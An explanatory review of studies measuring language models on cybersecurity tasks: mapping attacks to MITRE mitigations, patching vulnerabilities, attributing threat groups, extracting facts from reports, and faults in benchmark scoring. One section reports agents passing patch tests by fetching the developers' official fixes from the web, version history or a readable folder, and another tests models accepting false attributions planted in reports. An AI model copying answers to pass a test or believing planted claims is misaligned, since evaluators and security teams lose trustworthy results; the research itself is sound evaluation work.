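Reasonable advice can get a low score. In one AthenaBench scenario, an intruder gets brief physical access to a computer and plugs in a TinyPilot, a small device for controlling its keyboard, mouse and screen over a network. The correct answer, according to ATT&CK, is M1034 (Limit Hardware Installation). GPT-5 recommended M1030 (Network Segmentation) and scored zero. Its explanation was that isolating unauthorised devices would stop the intruder from connecting to the TinyPilot. This could work, unless the device had its own mobile connection.

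Conversely, a mitigation on MITRE's list may do little against a particular attack. The list for the scheduling scenario includes M1026, Privileged Account Management. For this technique, MITRE advises allowing only administrators to schedule priority processes. But the intruder already has an administrator's credentials, so that setting would not stop the attack. The broader measures under M1026, such as temporary administrator rights and stronger logins, might have prevented the intruder from gaining administrator access.

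The Snipe-IT flaw is similar. If an attacker reached it through technique T1190 (Exploit Public-Facing Application), MITRE's list would include both M1051, the update that removes the flaw, and M1026, which for T1190 means running the program under an account with few rights. M1026 is sensible in general because it limits what an attacker can do to the rest of the server, but the harm from this flaw stays inside Snipe-IT, where the permission check would still be missing. A benchmark would give a model as much credit for M1026 as for M1051.

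Security experts would have to rate a model's recommendations in full to judge how good its advice is, preferably without knowing which ones ATT&CK lists. For AthenaBench, Alam and colleagues only checked whether the numbers matched, and their prompt told the models not to give generic advice. Their results are therefore good evidence that models from 2024 and 2025 could not reliably reproduce ATT&CK's links from memory, but weak evidence about the quality of the models' advice. Even if the advice is good, a wrong number is still an error for a security team that uses ATT&CK numbers to record which attacks its defences cover.

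### A test of patches for six difficult flaws

Researchers can test patches more directly, by running the repaired program. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, reports the most patch attempts. The researchers tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six vulnerabilities in open-source software, including the Linux kernel, Google Chrome and the Exim mail server. All six became public between March and May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the official patches in training. The flaws had CVSS scores between 7.8 and 10.0, and each official patch changed several files, functions or routes through the code.

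The researchers tested three arrangements, in which the model wrote a single patch, could revise its patch using feedback from a validator, or could explore freely. They combined each arrangement with nine prompts, some of which contained incomplete or false information about the flaw. With 20 attempts per combination, this made 540 patches for each pairing of model and flaw, or 6,480 in total. They excluded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked for the official patch.

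1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports the results for the remaining 6,080. The table's last column gives an imaginary equivalent for the Snipe-IT flaw.

| Outcome | Share of patches | What this could mean for Snipe-IT |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw fixed, no unwanted changes | 26.0% | The program now checks permission wherever it should |
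| Flaw fixed, but other behaviour changed | 20.1% | The new check also locks out people who have permission |
| Flaw still open, new flaw added, or both | 53.9% | The program checks permission on one page but not on another that does the same thing |

Many of the unsuccessful patches fixed only some of the vulnerable code. Others changed how the program interpreted expressions, or rejected valid input along with malicious input. Some replaced a list of permitted values with a list of forbidden ones, which lets through anything its author did not think of.

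More than a third of the patches in the first two rows were also fragile, because they blocked the known route to the dangerous code without removing the danger. For example, a flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, let attackers pass their own commands to a component that evaluates expressions. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the input, which an attacker could get around by using different ones. A proper repair would replace the component with a restricted version.

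When the prompt contained carefully checked, correct guidance, 31 per cent of patches were clean fixes, compared with 15 per cent when it contained false information about the cause of the flaw or how to repair it. In automated systems where one model diagnoses a flaw and another repairs it, a mistaken diagnosis could therefore halve the chance of a clean fix.

An attempt with ChatGPT 5.5 cost $2.11 on average, and one with Opus 4.8 cost $2.81. At a success rate of 26 per cent, that comes to roughly $9.50 per clean fix. 1Password did not include the cost of identifying which patches are clean.

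### How far the 26 per cent figure applies

The study covers thousands of patches but only six vulnerabilities. Success varied so much between vulnerabilities that a different six could have produced a very different average. The researchers also chose flaws that were hard to repair, so the 26 per cent average is a poor estimate for routine ones.

The average also depends on how many of the prompts contained false information. 1Password acknowledges criticism that its constraints, including default tool settings and cost limits, may have held the models back. It updated the paper on 26 October 2026.

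Language models did most of the grading. The model that wrote each patch graded it in a fresh session, and the other model graded it too. The researchers averaged the two grades because the models differed in how they graded their own work, and they sent disagreements to human reviewers. But a model that misses a vulnerable route when writing a patch may miss it again when grading, and the second model may miss it too, which would make the patches look better than they are. A grader could also reject a sound patch because it differs from the official one.

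The researchers work for 1Password, a security vendor with a commercial interest in drawing attention to security problems. They published the patches and their software so that others can check the grades. According to 1Password's article, the hypothesis was that more than 67 per cent of patches would succeed. In the original paper, however, Mierczuk and colleagues expected the models to fail or add new flaws more than 30 per cent of the time. These hypotheses give opposite impressions of how surprising the result was.

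### When does a patch count as correct?

Many tests of automated patching use a simple rule. They run the proof of concept and accept the patch if the program no longer crashes. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, examined how much this rule misses. They collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects and put each patch through four checks:

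1. The program still builds.
2. The proof of concept does not cause the crash in any of ten runs.
3. The program passes the tests it already had.
4. The program passes the tests that its developers added when they fixed the bug themselves.

A bug in the range() function of the programming language PHP shows why the fourth check matters. The function lists the values between two limits. To decide whether both limits were text, the faulty code added the numerical codes for their types. Some mixtures of types gave a misleading total, so PHP treated a value that was not text as text and crashed.

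The developers replaced the addition with a direct check of the types. Another possible patch reports an error whenever one of the limits is not text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests, but the second rejects a mixture of a number and a numerical string, such as 9.9 and '0', which range() is supposed to accept. Only the developers' new test detects this mistake.

Le and colleagues ran three generations of Claude models on all 112 bugs.

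| Model | Stops the crash (%) | Passes existing tests (%) | Passes the developers' new tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7 | 97.3 | 43.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8 | 94.6 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2 | 94.6 | 60.7 |

About a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash failed the developers' tests. Nearly every patch passed the existing tests, so those tests did little to identify the ones that would fail.

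From Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, results on the developers' tests rose by 16.9 percentage points, more than the 12.5-point rise in crash prevention. Le and colleagues, who report these figures, nevertheless write that the test results improved much more slowly. Their description fits better if progress is measured by the share of failures eliminated. Opus 4.7 failed to stop the crash 56 per cent less often than Sonnet 4.0, but failed the developers' tests only 30 per cent less often.

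The developers' tests may check details of one solution, so a different but sound repair could fail. Le and colleagues therefore regard the pass rate as a lower bound on patch quality. Opus 4.7's figure of 60.7 per cent also has a margin of error of about nine points, because it is based on 112 bugs.

### Near-perfect scores and stricter checks

The strongest result in favour of automated patching is a score of 97.3 per cent on SEC-bench, a set of 300 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved it through the company's coding agent, Codex. An agent here is a language model with software that lets it read files, edit code and run commands. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) report the score in *PatchBench*, but they doubted that the agent had really fixed that many vulnerabilities, because SEC-bench accepts any patch that stops one known crash.

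One of their examples is CVE-2022-1276, a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. The mruby compiler is supposed to pack a call's arguments (the values passed to a piece of code) into a single list when there are 15 or more. One kind of call always adds two values to the ordinary arguments, so packing should begin at 13 ordinary arguments, but the compiler began at 14. A call with exactly 13 therefore had 15 arguments in total that were not packed. The part of mruby that runs the program then treated an ordinary value as the list and read memory it should not have touched.

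The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. The agent instead added a check where the program had crashed to confirm that the value was a list. This stopped the reported crash, but other routines that read arguments remained vulnerable. If the first argument was a list, the check passed and the program silently used the wrong values.

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to detect patches of this kind. It has 213 tasks from 32 projects, and in each task the code that needs repair is outside the functions named in the crash report. The researchers moved old flaws into newer versions of the programs and rewrote the surrounding code so that an agent could not reproduce a patch from memory. They also prepared a correct patch for each task by hand.

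The tests of an agent's patch used fuzzing, which generates large numbers of inputs automatically. The patch had to stop every crash that the flaw caused on these inputs. On harmless inputs, the patched program had to give the same results as the version with the correct patch, without new memory errors. It also had to pass the project's own tests.

The researchers tested 11 systems, including these five:

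| System | Stops the known crash (%) | Also stops related crashes (%) | Passes every check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 59.2 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1 | 81.2 | 58.2 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 56.8 |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9 | 61.0 | 44.1 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Testing only whether the known crash stops can also misrank systems. GPT-5 stopped the crash far more often than Gemini 3.5 Flash, but Gemini solved slightly more tasks.

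Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the known crash but failed another check, 41 added a local safeguard near the point of the crash, such as a check on the size of a value, but other inputs could still exploit the flaw by another route. Other systems' patches changed the wrong part of the program or removed the feature that contained the flaw. In nDPI, a program for analysing network traffic, one system stopped a memory error by deleting the code that extracted information about encrypted connections. A less common mistake was a safeguard so broad that it rejected valid input.

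Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased the Codex score only from 59.2 to 61.5 per cent. Every system failed on the same 67 of the 213 tasks.

When the researchers read the Codex patches that had passed PatchBench's checks, they found that 7.1 per cent left part of the cause unrepaired. But they had deliberately chosen flaws whose cause is hard to locate, so the agents would probably do better on ordinary ones. OpenAI supported the research with gifts, although the results are unfavourable to its models.

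Opus 4.8 was tested in both PatchBench and 1Password's study. It solved 56.8 per cent of the PatchBench tasks, but only 26.0 per cent of the patches in 1Password's study were clean fixes. The second figure is an average that includes ChatGPT 5.5, and the tasks also differed. Agents in PatchBench had a working proof of concept and the tools to build and test the program. 1Password sometimes allowed only one attempt or supplied false information, and it chose flaws that needed changes in several places. The PatchBench figure is a better guide to what a well-equipped agent can do with memory errors in C and C++, while 1Password's shows how much worse the results can be under less favourable conditions.

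### Copied answers and false failures

An agent can also pass a test by finding the official patch. Le and colleagues observed one agent with web access fetch the developers' fix within its first four actions after reading the bug description. Another searched the project's version history and found an earlier change that contained the solution, and a third found the official patch in a folder the researchers had left readable. A human programmer might also look through the version history, so doing so is not necessarily cheating, but finding an existing fix would not help with a flaw that nobody has repaired yet.

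It is harder to rule out that the models remembered the patches. Shen and colleagues compared agents' patches on SEC-bench with the developers' originals, using a measure that ignores superficial differences such as comments. On average, 25 per cent of the patches from three systems were extremely similar to the originals. When the same models worked without agent software and saw only the relevant piece of code, the figure was 11 per cent. Similarity does not prove that a model remembered the patch, because a missing size check may have only one obvious repair. An agent that can examine the whole program may also be more likely to work out the developers' solution.

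Faults in an evaluation can also make a model look worse than it is. In one case from Le and colleagues, an agent repaired a flaw correctly and updated a test to cover it. The developers had changed the same test, so the grading software could not add their version and recorded a failure. In other runs, a hidden safety check in Claude Code could not reach the model it needed and delayed every command by about two minutes, which could use up the task's time limit.

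Small differences in the instructions also affect the results. Sonnet 4.0 stopped the crash in 92 per cent of the C and C++ bugs when the prompt explained how to build and test the program, compared with 72 per cent without the explanation. Its pass rate on the developers' tests rose only from 28 to 36 per cent, a difference of two bugs out of 25. Pogorelec (2026) suggests in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* that buyers of patching tools ask vendors about these details, including whether the agent had internet access and whether the score included the developers' tests.

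### Progress and use in real projects

Coding agents have quickly become better at patching vulnerabilities. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* reports results on 63 vulnerabilities from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Experts wrote these flaws for the competition, so models are less likely to have memorised the repairs. In 2025, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly patched 33 of them. By early 2026, the best combinations of agent and model correctly patched about 45, or 71 per cent.

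Models working with specialists can also contribute to patches that maintainers accept. According to OpenAI's *patch the planet*, engineers from the security company Trail of Bits worked full-time with Codex and GPT-5.5-Cyber on 19 open-source projects. They found hundreds of security issues and merged dozens of patches. OpenAI does not say how many of the models' patches the engineers corrected or discarded before merging, so the number of merged patches does not measure how often a model gets a repair right by itself.

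## Why do models miss questions about attackers' tools and groups?

These questions depend on many specific facts, such as which vulnerabilities a group has exploited, and models from 2024 and 2025 often could not recall them. Some of the misses are due to faulty tests. For example, CTIBench's sample question about tools has a wrong answer key, so missing it is not evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. Attributing an attack to a group is also hard because even a model that remembered everything about the known groups would have to judge which one best fits incomplete evidence.

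### Obscure facts and overlapping names

According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October, version 20 of ATT&CK contains 971 pieces of software and 182 groups. Many of the facts about them are obscure. One question that all five CTIBench models missed was which malware responds to a "magic packet", a specially formed piece of network traffic. The expected answer is Penquin. A model has little chance to learn this if few web pages mention it, although nobody has counted how often such facts occur in the models' training data.

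The catalogue also changes. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April describes version 19, which had 22 fewer pieces of software and four fewer groups. That version also split Defense Evasion, one of the goals by which ATT&CK sorts techniques, into Stealth and Defense Impairment. A model trained before the split may still use the old heading.

Names cause further confusion because security companies often name the same group independently. MITRE's *Magic Hound* (2018) lists eight other names for an Iranian-sponsored espionage group, including APT35, Charming Kitten and TA453. Malpedia's *APT35*, an entry in another catalogue, leaves out TA453 and two more of these names but adds others, such as COBALT MIRAGE. In version 8 of ATT&CK, MITRE treated Charming Kitten as a separate group whose activity overlapped with Magic Hound's. That version also listed Rocket Kitten as another name for Magic Hound,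 but the current entry does not. A model may have learned all these accounts.

Groups also share tools. Magic Hound and many other attackers use PsExec and Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from Windows. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025), a study of how distinctive groups' behaviour is, found that only 52 groups (6.4 per cent) had techniques specific to them. Adding the technique numbers printed in threat reports raised this to 119 groups (14.7 per cent). Most groups therefore can't be identified by a single technique, though a combination might identify them.

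### Accuracy on ATT&CK and CWE questions

On CTIBench's knowledge questions, models generally did better on CWE than on ATT&CK. Alam and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the five, reached 75.65 per cent, apparently on the CWE questions, and 71.0 per cent on the whole test. If 750 of the 2,500 questions came from CWE, its accuracy on the rest, most of them from MITRE's other material, was about 69 per cent:

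- Correct answers on the whole test = 0.710 × 2,500 = 1,775
- Correct answers on CWE = 0.7565 × 750 = about 567
- Accuracy on the other questions = (1,775 − 567) / 1,750 = 69.0 per cent

A gap of almost seven points is too large to be chance with this many questions, but it is not dramatic. Alam and colleagues attribute it to the faster changes in ATT&CK. Another possible reason is that CWE names, such as "Missing Authorization", usually describe the weakness, whereas a reader can't tell from the name Penquin what the malware does.

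Newer models score higher on AthenaBench's knowledge test. Alam and colleagues report 78.7 per cent for GPT-4, 85.2 for GPT-4o and 92.0 for GPT-5. But GPT-5 also generated the questions, which may have given it an advantage. Some questions also require little knowledge of particular tools. One is about containing malware called KONNI after it has altered a Windows service. The correct option is to disable that service and block the malicious file, which a model could infer without any knowledge of KONNI.

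### A wrong answer key

Another question that all five CTIBench models missed asks which of four "tools" can use PowerShell, a Windows scripting language, to discover e-mail accounts. The expected answer is Magic Hound, which is a group. The current ATT&CK entries support a different option:

| Option | Type in ATT&CK | How it finds e-mail accounts |
|---|---|---|
| TrickBot | Software | Collects addresses from Outlook |
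| MailSniper | Software, classed as a tool | Gets account names with the Get-GlobalAddressList command |
| Magic Hound (expected answer) | Group | Has used PowerShell |
| Lizar | Software | Collects accounts from Outlook and Thunderbird |

MITRE's *Account Discovery* (2020), the entry for the technique in the question, identifies Get-GlobalAddressList as a PowerShell command. MITRE's *MailSniper* (2019) classifies MailSniper as a tool. MailSniper is the best answer, so the answer key is wrong.

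GPT-4o wrote the question and may have chosen the answer by matching the word "PowerShell", which appears in only one of the four descriptions, Magic Hound's. The human reviewers had access to the source page but did not correct the answer key.

Alam and colleagues do not report which option each model chose, so their result cannot show that all five models were wrong. A model that chose MailSniper was right, while one that chose TrickBot or Lizar was wrong whichever answer key is used.

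MITRE has revised some of these entries since CTIBench appeared in June 2024, when version 15.1 was current according to MITRE's *Version History*. But the revisions are unlikely to explain the mistake, since Magic Hound was already listed as a group in version 8.

A third question is about how Clop ransomware avoids detection in a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing suspicious programs. The expected answer is "Using the sleep command", but another option is "Calling NtDelayExecution". On Windows, the standard Sleep function calls NtDelayExecution, so a model could identify the technique correctly and still be marked wrong.

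### Attribution scores

Alam and colleagues report two scores for CTIBench's attribution task. The strict score counts only correct answers, while the lenient score also counts plausible answers that name a related group.

| Model | Correct, out of 50 | Correct or plausible, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 26 (52%) | 43 (86%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 26 (52%) | 40 (80%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22 (44%) | 31 (62%) |
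| Gemini 1.5 | 19 (38%) | 37 (74%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 14 (28%) | 18 (36%) |

The lenient score can give credit for a serious mistake. GPT-4 Turbo once named APT35 for a report about MuddyWater, and the answer counted as plausible because both groups are Iranian and have similar targets and methods. But Alam and colleagues link MuddyWater to Iran's intelligence ministry, while MITRE thinks APT35 probably works for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The answer might still help a company choose its defences, but it would mislead a government that wanted to know who was responsible.

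GPT-4 Turbo mistook APT41, a Chinese group, for APT29, a Russian one, and its answer counted as wrong under both scoring methods. It reasoned that APT29 had been active since 2012 and carried out state-sponsored espionage, but both are also true of APT41.

Alam and colleagues tested models on AthenaBench without web search. GPT-5 attributed 39 of 100 reports correctly, GPT-4o 35, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 31 each, and the open models between 15 and 26. With 100 reports, GPT-5's result has a margin of error of about ten points, so its lead over GPT-4o may be due to chance. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, accuracy improved far less on attribution than on naming attack techniques, where it more than doubled.

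Llama 3 70B scored 52 per cent on the earlier test and 22 per cent on AthenaBench, so the lower scores on AthenaBench do not mean that models became worse. The two tests used different reports. For AthenaBench, GPT-5 also condensed each report into a list of facts and left out any sentence that named another group, which may have removed useful context.

### Why attribution is an inference

Some attribution questions mostly test memory. In AthenaBench's sample case, the attackers controlled their malware through Google Sheets and Google Drive, and the summary names three malware families, including TOUGHPROGRESS. The expected answer is APT41. A model that has learned who uses TOUGHPROGRESS can answer from that name alone.

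CTIBench hides the names of attackers' groups and tools, so the model has to identify a group from its methods, targets and servers, which may fit several groups. Alam and colleagues call this abductive reasoning, which means choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence.

A clue helps only if it is more likely under one explanation than another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack came from either group A or group B and that both are equally likely at first:

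- The attackers used Mimikatz, which appears in 60 per cent of A's attacks and 50 per cent of B's. The odds in favour of A become 0.60 / 0.50 = 1.2 to 1, a probability of 55 per cent.
- They also used a custom program that appears in 30 per cent of A's attacks and 1 per cent of B's. If the two clues are independent, the odds become 1.2 × 0.30 / 0.01 = 36 to 1, a probability of 97 per cent.

Remembering that group A uses Mimikatz therefore does little to help a model unless it also knows how common Mimikatz is among other groups. GPT-4 Turbo's reasons for naming APT29 had the same weakness, because neither APT29's start date nor its state backing distinguished it from APT41.

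Real investigations are harder still, because attackers can plant false clues and the group may be new. Both benchmarks require the model to name a known group, so neither gives credit for concluding that the evidence is insufficient.

### Extracting facts from full-length reports

Models also make mistakes when a report names the attackers and they only have to find the relevant facts in it. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 reports about attacks between 2008 and 2020. The reports covered 86 groups and averaged 3,009 words. Several earlier studies with better results had used single sentences or short paragraphs.

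The table shows the range of precision and recall across the three models without worked examples.

| Fact to extract | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Group | 87–89 | 87–89 |
| Campaign (group and starting date) | 72–77 | 72–77 |
| Exploited vulnerabilities | 67–72 | 87–90 |
| Attack methods | 53–68 | 74–83 |

The models therefore missed 10 to 13 per cent of the exploited vulnerabilities. They also listed many that did not belong. At GPT-4o's rates, a set of reports with 100 exploited vulnerabilities would give these results:

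- Found = 0.87 × 100 = 87, so 13 are missing
- Total listed = 87 / 0.67 = about 130
- Wrongly listed = 130 − 87 = 43

A security team that relied on this list would miss 13 vulnerabilities used in those attacks and spend time on 43 that were not. Mezzi and colleagues blame these errors on background material in long reports, which often describes other groups and earlier attacks by the same group.

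They conclude that worked examples and fine-tuning do not significantly improve the results. That is too broad for vulnerabilities, where examples raised the F1 score of all three models, in Mistral's case from 0.80 to 0.85. The fine-tuning results are also doubtful, because the published scores for GPT-4o and Mistral are identical in all nine categories of fact. This is very unlikely for two different models and suggests a copying mistake.

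### Group profiles

Mezzi and colleagues also gave the models each group's name and a description, then asked for five kinds of fact about the group. The models had to rely much more on memory for this task. The table shows recall without worked examples.

| Fact about the group | GPT-4o (%) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (%) | Mistral Large 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 85 | 72 | 77 |
| Country | 70 | 73 | 78 |
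| Attack methods | 52 | 54 | 58 |
| Type of attacker | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| Exploited vulnerabilities | 6 | 13 | 17 |

This pattern fits the idea that rare facts are hardest to recall. Writers often mention a group's country and goals, and the description may hint at them. They much less often list the CVE numbers of the vulnerabilities the group has exploited, and a model cannot work out a CVE number from other facts. Most of the vulnerabilities the models did list were also wrong, with precision between 10 and 21 per cent.

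The 2 per cent score for type of attacker probably has another cause. The categories are criminal, nation-state actor and spy, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time. A score far below that suggests that the models misunderstood the categories, which overlap because a spy may work for a state. With worked examples, Gemini rose to 54 per cent and Mistral to 36 per cent. This improvement makes it unlikely that the models had almost no relevant knowledge, which is how Mezzi and colleagues interpret the low score.

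Most of the profile scores for models given worked examples or fine-tuning are multiples of 4 per cent, which would fit a test on only 25 groups. With so few groups, Mistral's fall from 78 to 64 per cent on countries could easily be chance, though Mezzi and colleagues present it as harm from worked examples.

### Repeated runs and confidence

Mezzi and colleagues ran each model ten times on the same input, with settings meant to make the answers as stable as possible, and calculated a range for the average score. For extraction, the ranges were at most about three percentage points wide. For group profiles, the widest range was six points, when Gemini listed exploited vulnerabilities.

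These narrow ranges show that overall scores were fairly stable, but individual answers could still have changed between runs. If a model found a vulnerability in one report only on its first run, and a vulnerability in another report only on its second, its overall score would stay the same. The experiment therefore does not measure how often an analyst who asked the same question twice would get different answers.

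A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two. Mezzi and colleagues calculated GPT-4o's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the words in its answers. The error was 0.28 for extracted vulnerabilities and 0.16 for extracted group names. It reached 0.47 for attack methods in group profiles.

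After fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave no correct answers about which vulnerabilities the groups had exploited, and its calibration error was 0.91. Calibration error alone does not show whether a model is too confident or not confident enough, but a model with zero accuracy can only be too confident, so GPT-4o's average confidence must have been about 91 per cent.

### Tests of newer models

In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) tested three newer models on the same collection of reports in October: GPT-6.1-Sol and two inexpensive models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. The study covers only some of the earlier findings.

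| Finding on the 2024 models | What the October 2026 study tested |
|---|---|
| Missed vulnerabilities | Tested, with similar recall |
| Wrongly listed vulnerabilities | Tested, but with stricter scoring |
| Poor group profiles from memory | Not tested |
| Small changes between identical runs | Not repeated; five varied answers served as a measure of confidence |
| Poor calibration of word probabilities | Tested on the confidence that models state in words instead |

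GPT-6.1-Sol found 89.9 per cent of the exploited vulnerabilities, GLM 88.4 per cent and DeepSeek 85.5 per cent. These percentages would fit a test set of 69 vulnerabilities, of which the models missed seven, eight and ten respectively. Results on this measure show no sign of progress since 2024.

Precision for vulnerabilities was 6 to 7 per cent. This is not comparable with the earlier 67 to 72 per cent because Qian counted every vulnerability a model listed, while the reference answers contain only the main ones. Nearly all the extra vulnerabilities appeared somewhere in the reports. In a sample covering groups, vulnerabilities and attack methods, Qian estimates that 65.6 per cent of the errors were background mentions and 1.2 per cent had no support in the text. Language models classified the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain, but they support Mezzi and colleagues' explanation.

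Identifying the group can still require knowledge that isn't in the report. Five reports about the Gamaredon group, for example, use only the name "Operation Armageddon", so a model can't give the expected answer without having learned that this name is linked to Gamaredon.

All three newer models were also overconfident. DeepSeek and GLM typically stated a confidence above 80 per cent, but only 5 to 32 per cent of their answers counted as correct. According to Qian, this overconfidence remained even when answers that were relevant to the attack but missing from the reference list counted as correct.

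Qian then took 45 reports and added a sentence to each that falsely blamed the attack on another organisation. DeepSeek accepted the false attribution in 73.3 per cent of cases and GLM in 95.6 per cent. A model that sees only the report may be unable to detect that the sentence is false. In another version, the report did contain the information needed to avoid the error, because the added sentence mentioned a fake vulnerability and stated that it had nothing to do with the case. DeepSeek still connected the vulnerability to the attack in 26.7 per cent of the reports, and GLM did so in 4.5 per cent.

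Neither study examined how useful a complete profile would be to an analyst. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) comes closer by having experts grade profiles that models write from an article and their wider knowledge. The criteria include accuracy, completeness and whether the model attributes its claims to the right sources.

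## How much of the measured failure comes from the tests?

Faults in the tests explain much of the failure measured in weaker models, but little of it in the strongest models of early 2026. In a September 2026 audit, Berriche and colleagues ran ten models on 48,662 questions from eight security benchmarks, including CTIBench and AthenaBench, first using each benchmark's own procedure and then a common one. Switching to the common procedure raised some scores by more than 80 percentage points, but the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on CTIBench and AthenaBench changed very little.

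Wrong reference labels are harder to deal with. Better software cannot correct an answer key, and people who score the same vulnerability often disagree.

### From prompt to final score

To score a model, a benchmark's software sends it a prompt, collects the text it generates, extracts an answer, compares that answer with the label and combines the results. A fault at any of these stages can be mistaken for a gap in the model's knowledge.

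The prompt for CyberMetric, a multiple-choice test of security knowledge, specified the answer format "ANSWER: X", where X stood for a letter. Gemma 4 usually copied the X instead of giving a letter. Foundation-Sec, a small security model, returned nothing for 490 of the 500 questions and scored 1.0 per cent, compared with a median of 91.9 per cent for unaffected models. Under the common procedure, which removes the X, Foundation-Sec scored 85.2 per cent and Gemma 95.2 per cent.

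SecEval, another multiple-choice test, failed at the generation stage because it limits answers to five tokens (word fragments), while the service that ran GPT-5.4 accepts no limit below 16. The service rejected all 2,189 requests. The scoring code then searched the error messages for the letters A to D and scored GPT-5.4 at 0.3 per cent. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4 per cent.

The prompt for CTIBench's severity task asks for the CVSS vector on the last line, but the released code takes the last vector it finds anywhere in the answer. AthenaBench's code reads only the final line. Berriche and colleagues applied both rules to the same 10,000 CTIBench answers. At least one rule found a vector in 7,142 of them, and the two rules gave different results for 30.4 per cent of those. In one case, the security model Primus-Merged wrote the correct vector and then continued with unrelated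 text about a course unit. CTIBench's rule marked the answer correct, while AthenaBench's rule found no answer.

The scoring stage can produce even larger differences. In CTIBench's weakness-type task, Gemma 4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were right. The released code leaves unreadable answers out of the denominator:

- Correct answers / readable answers = 2 / 2 = 100 per cent
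- Correct answers / all questions = 2 / 1,000 = 0.2 per cent

Neither figure measures Gemma's knowledge. Most of its other outputs contained text but no CWE number, and it scored 70.9 per cent under the common procedure.

Aggregation, the last stage, can carry such errors into a comparison. Under the common procedure, Gemma scored 78.3 per cent on SecEval, slightly better than on weakness types. If its 100 per cent on weakness types appeared next to its 9.5 per cent on SecEval, which counts every question, a reader would conclude that Gemma is excellent at naming weaknesses and very poor at general security questions.

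### Unreadable and misleading severity vectors

The 30.4 per cent disagreement over CVSS vectors comes almost entirely from weaker models. The rate was 96.5 per cent for Primus-Merged and 52.8 per cent for Qwen3.6, but 0.1 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and zero for GPT-5.4. This fault therefore matters only to teams that use weaker models, such as a small model run on their own computers.

When scoring severity answers, AthenaBench's code also leaves out those without a readable vector. When Berriche and colleagues counted each one as an error of 10 points, the largest possible, Gemma's score fell from 85.4 per cent to zero. The median fall among the nine affected models was 55.9 percentage points.

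Such large falls depend on the size of the penalty. Gemma's readable answers were off by about 1.12 points on average, and AthenaBench divides the average error by 7.7. If a tenth of a similar model's answers were unreadable, its score would be:

- Average error = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1.12 = 2.01
- Score = 1 − 2.01 / 7.7 = 73.9 per cent

If the readable answers are this accurate, the score reaches zero once about 74 per cent of all answers are unreadable. Even with perfect readable answers, the threshold would be only 77 per cent. The penalised score is a useful warning to anyone whose software needs a vector in a fixed format, but it is a poor measure of how well a model judges severity. When Berriche and colleagues ran Gemma again under the common procedure, it scored 87.8 per cent, more than GPT-5.4.

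The example vector that Alam and colleagues included in the CTIBench prompt to show the answer format could push severity scores upwards. It has the most severe value for every rating except Scope, which is Unchanged, and its score is 9.8. A model might copy it or choose similar values, and code that accepts a vector from anywhere in the answer might take the example as the model's answer if the model repeats it. The audit did not test a different example, so the size of this effect is unknown.

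Copying cannot explain every overestimate. One CTIBench description is of a flaw that lets an attacker with high privileges on the device disrupt its service. Availability is the only impact rated High in the label, which gives a score of 4.4. Both Llama 3 models correctly rated the attack as local and the privileges as high, both of which differ from the example, but they also rated Integrity High, which raises the score to 6.0. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly rated Integrity High and Availability None, but the formula still gives 4.4 for its vector, so the benchmark recorded an error of zero.

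### Scores under the common procedure

The common procedure uses the same generation settings wherever possible and counts unreadable answers as failures. GPT-5.4 extracts and grades the answers, accepting different names for the same group of attackers. To check whether GPT-5.4 favoured its own answers, Berriche and colleagues had Sonnet 4.6 regrade the answers of nine models, including GPT-5.4. The two graders agreed on 99.6 per cent of verdicts, and GPT-5.4 scored only 0.22 points higher when it graded itself.

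The table gives each score under the original procedure and then under the common one. Attribution scores count only correct answers, not plausible ones.

| Model | CTIBench severity, average error in points | AthenaBench severity (%) | AthenaBench mitigation, F1 (%) | CTIBench attribution (%) | AthenaBench attribution (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.80 → 0.81 | 88.6 → 88.7 | 60.1 → 59.6 | 86 → 82 | 47 → 42 |
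| GPT-5.4 | 0.98 → 1.02 | 85.8 → 85.7 | 40.7 → 41.4 | 74 → 70 | 33 → 30 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.38 → 0.93 | 85.4 → 87.8 | 0.0 → 21.5 | 20 → 50 | 7 → 22 |
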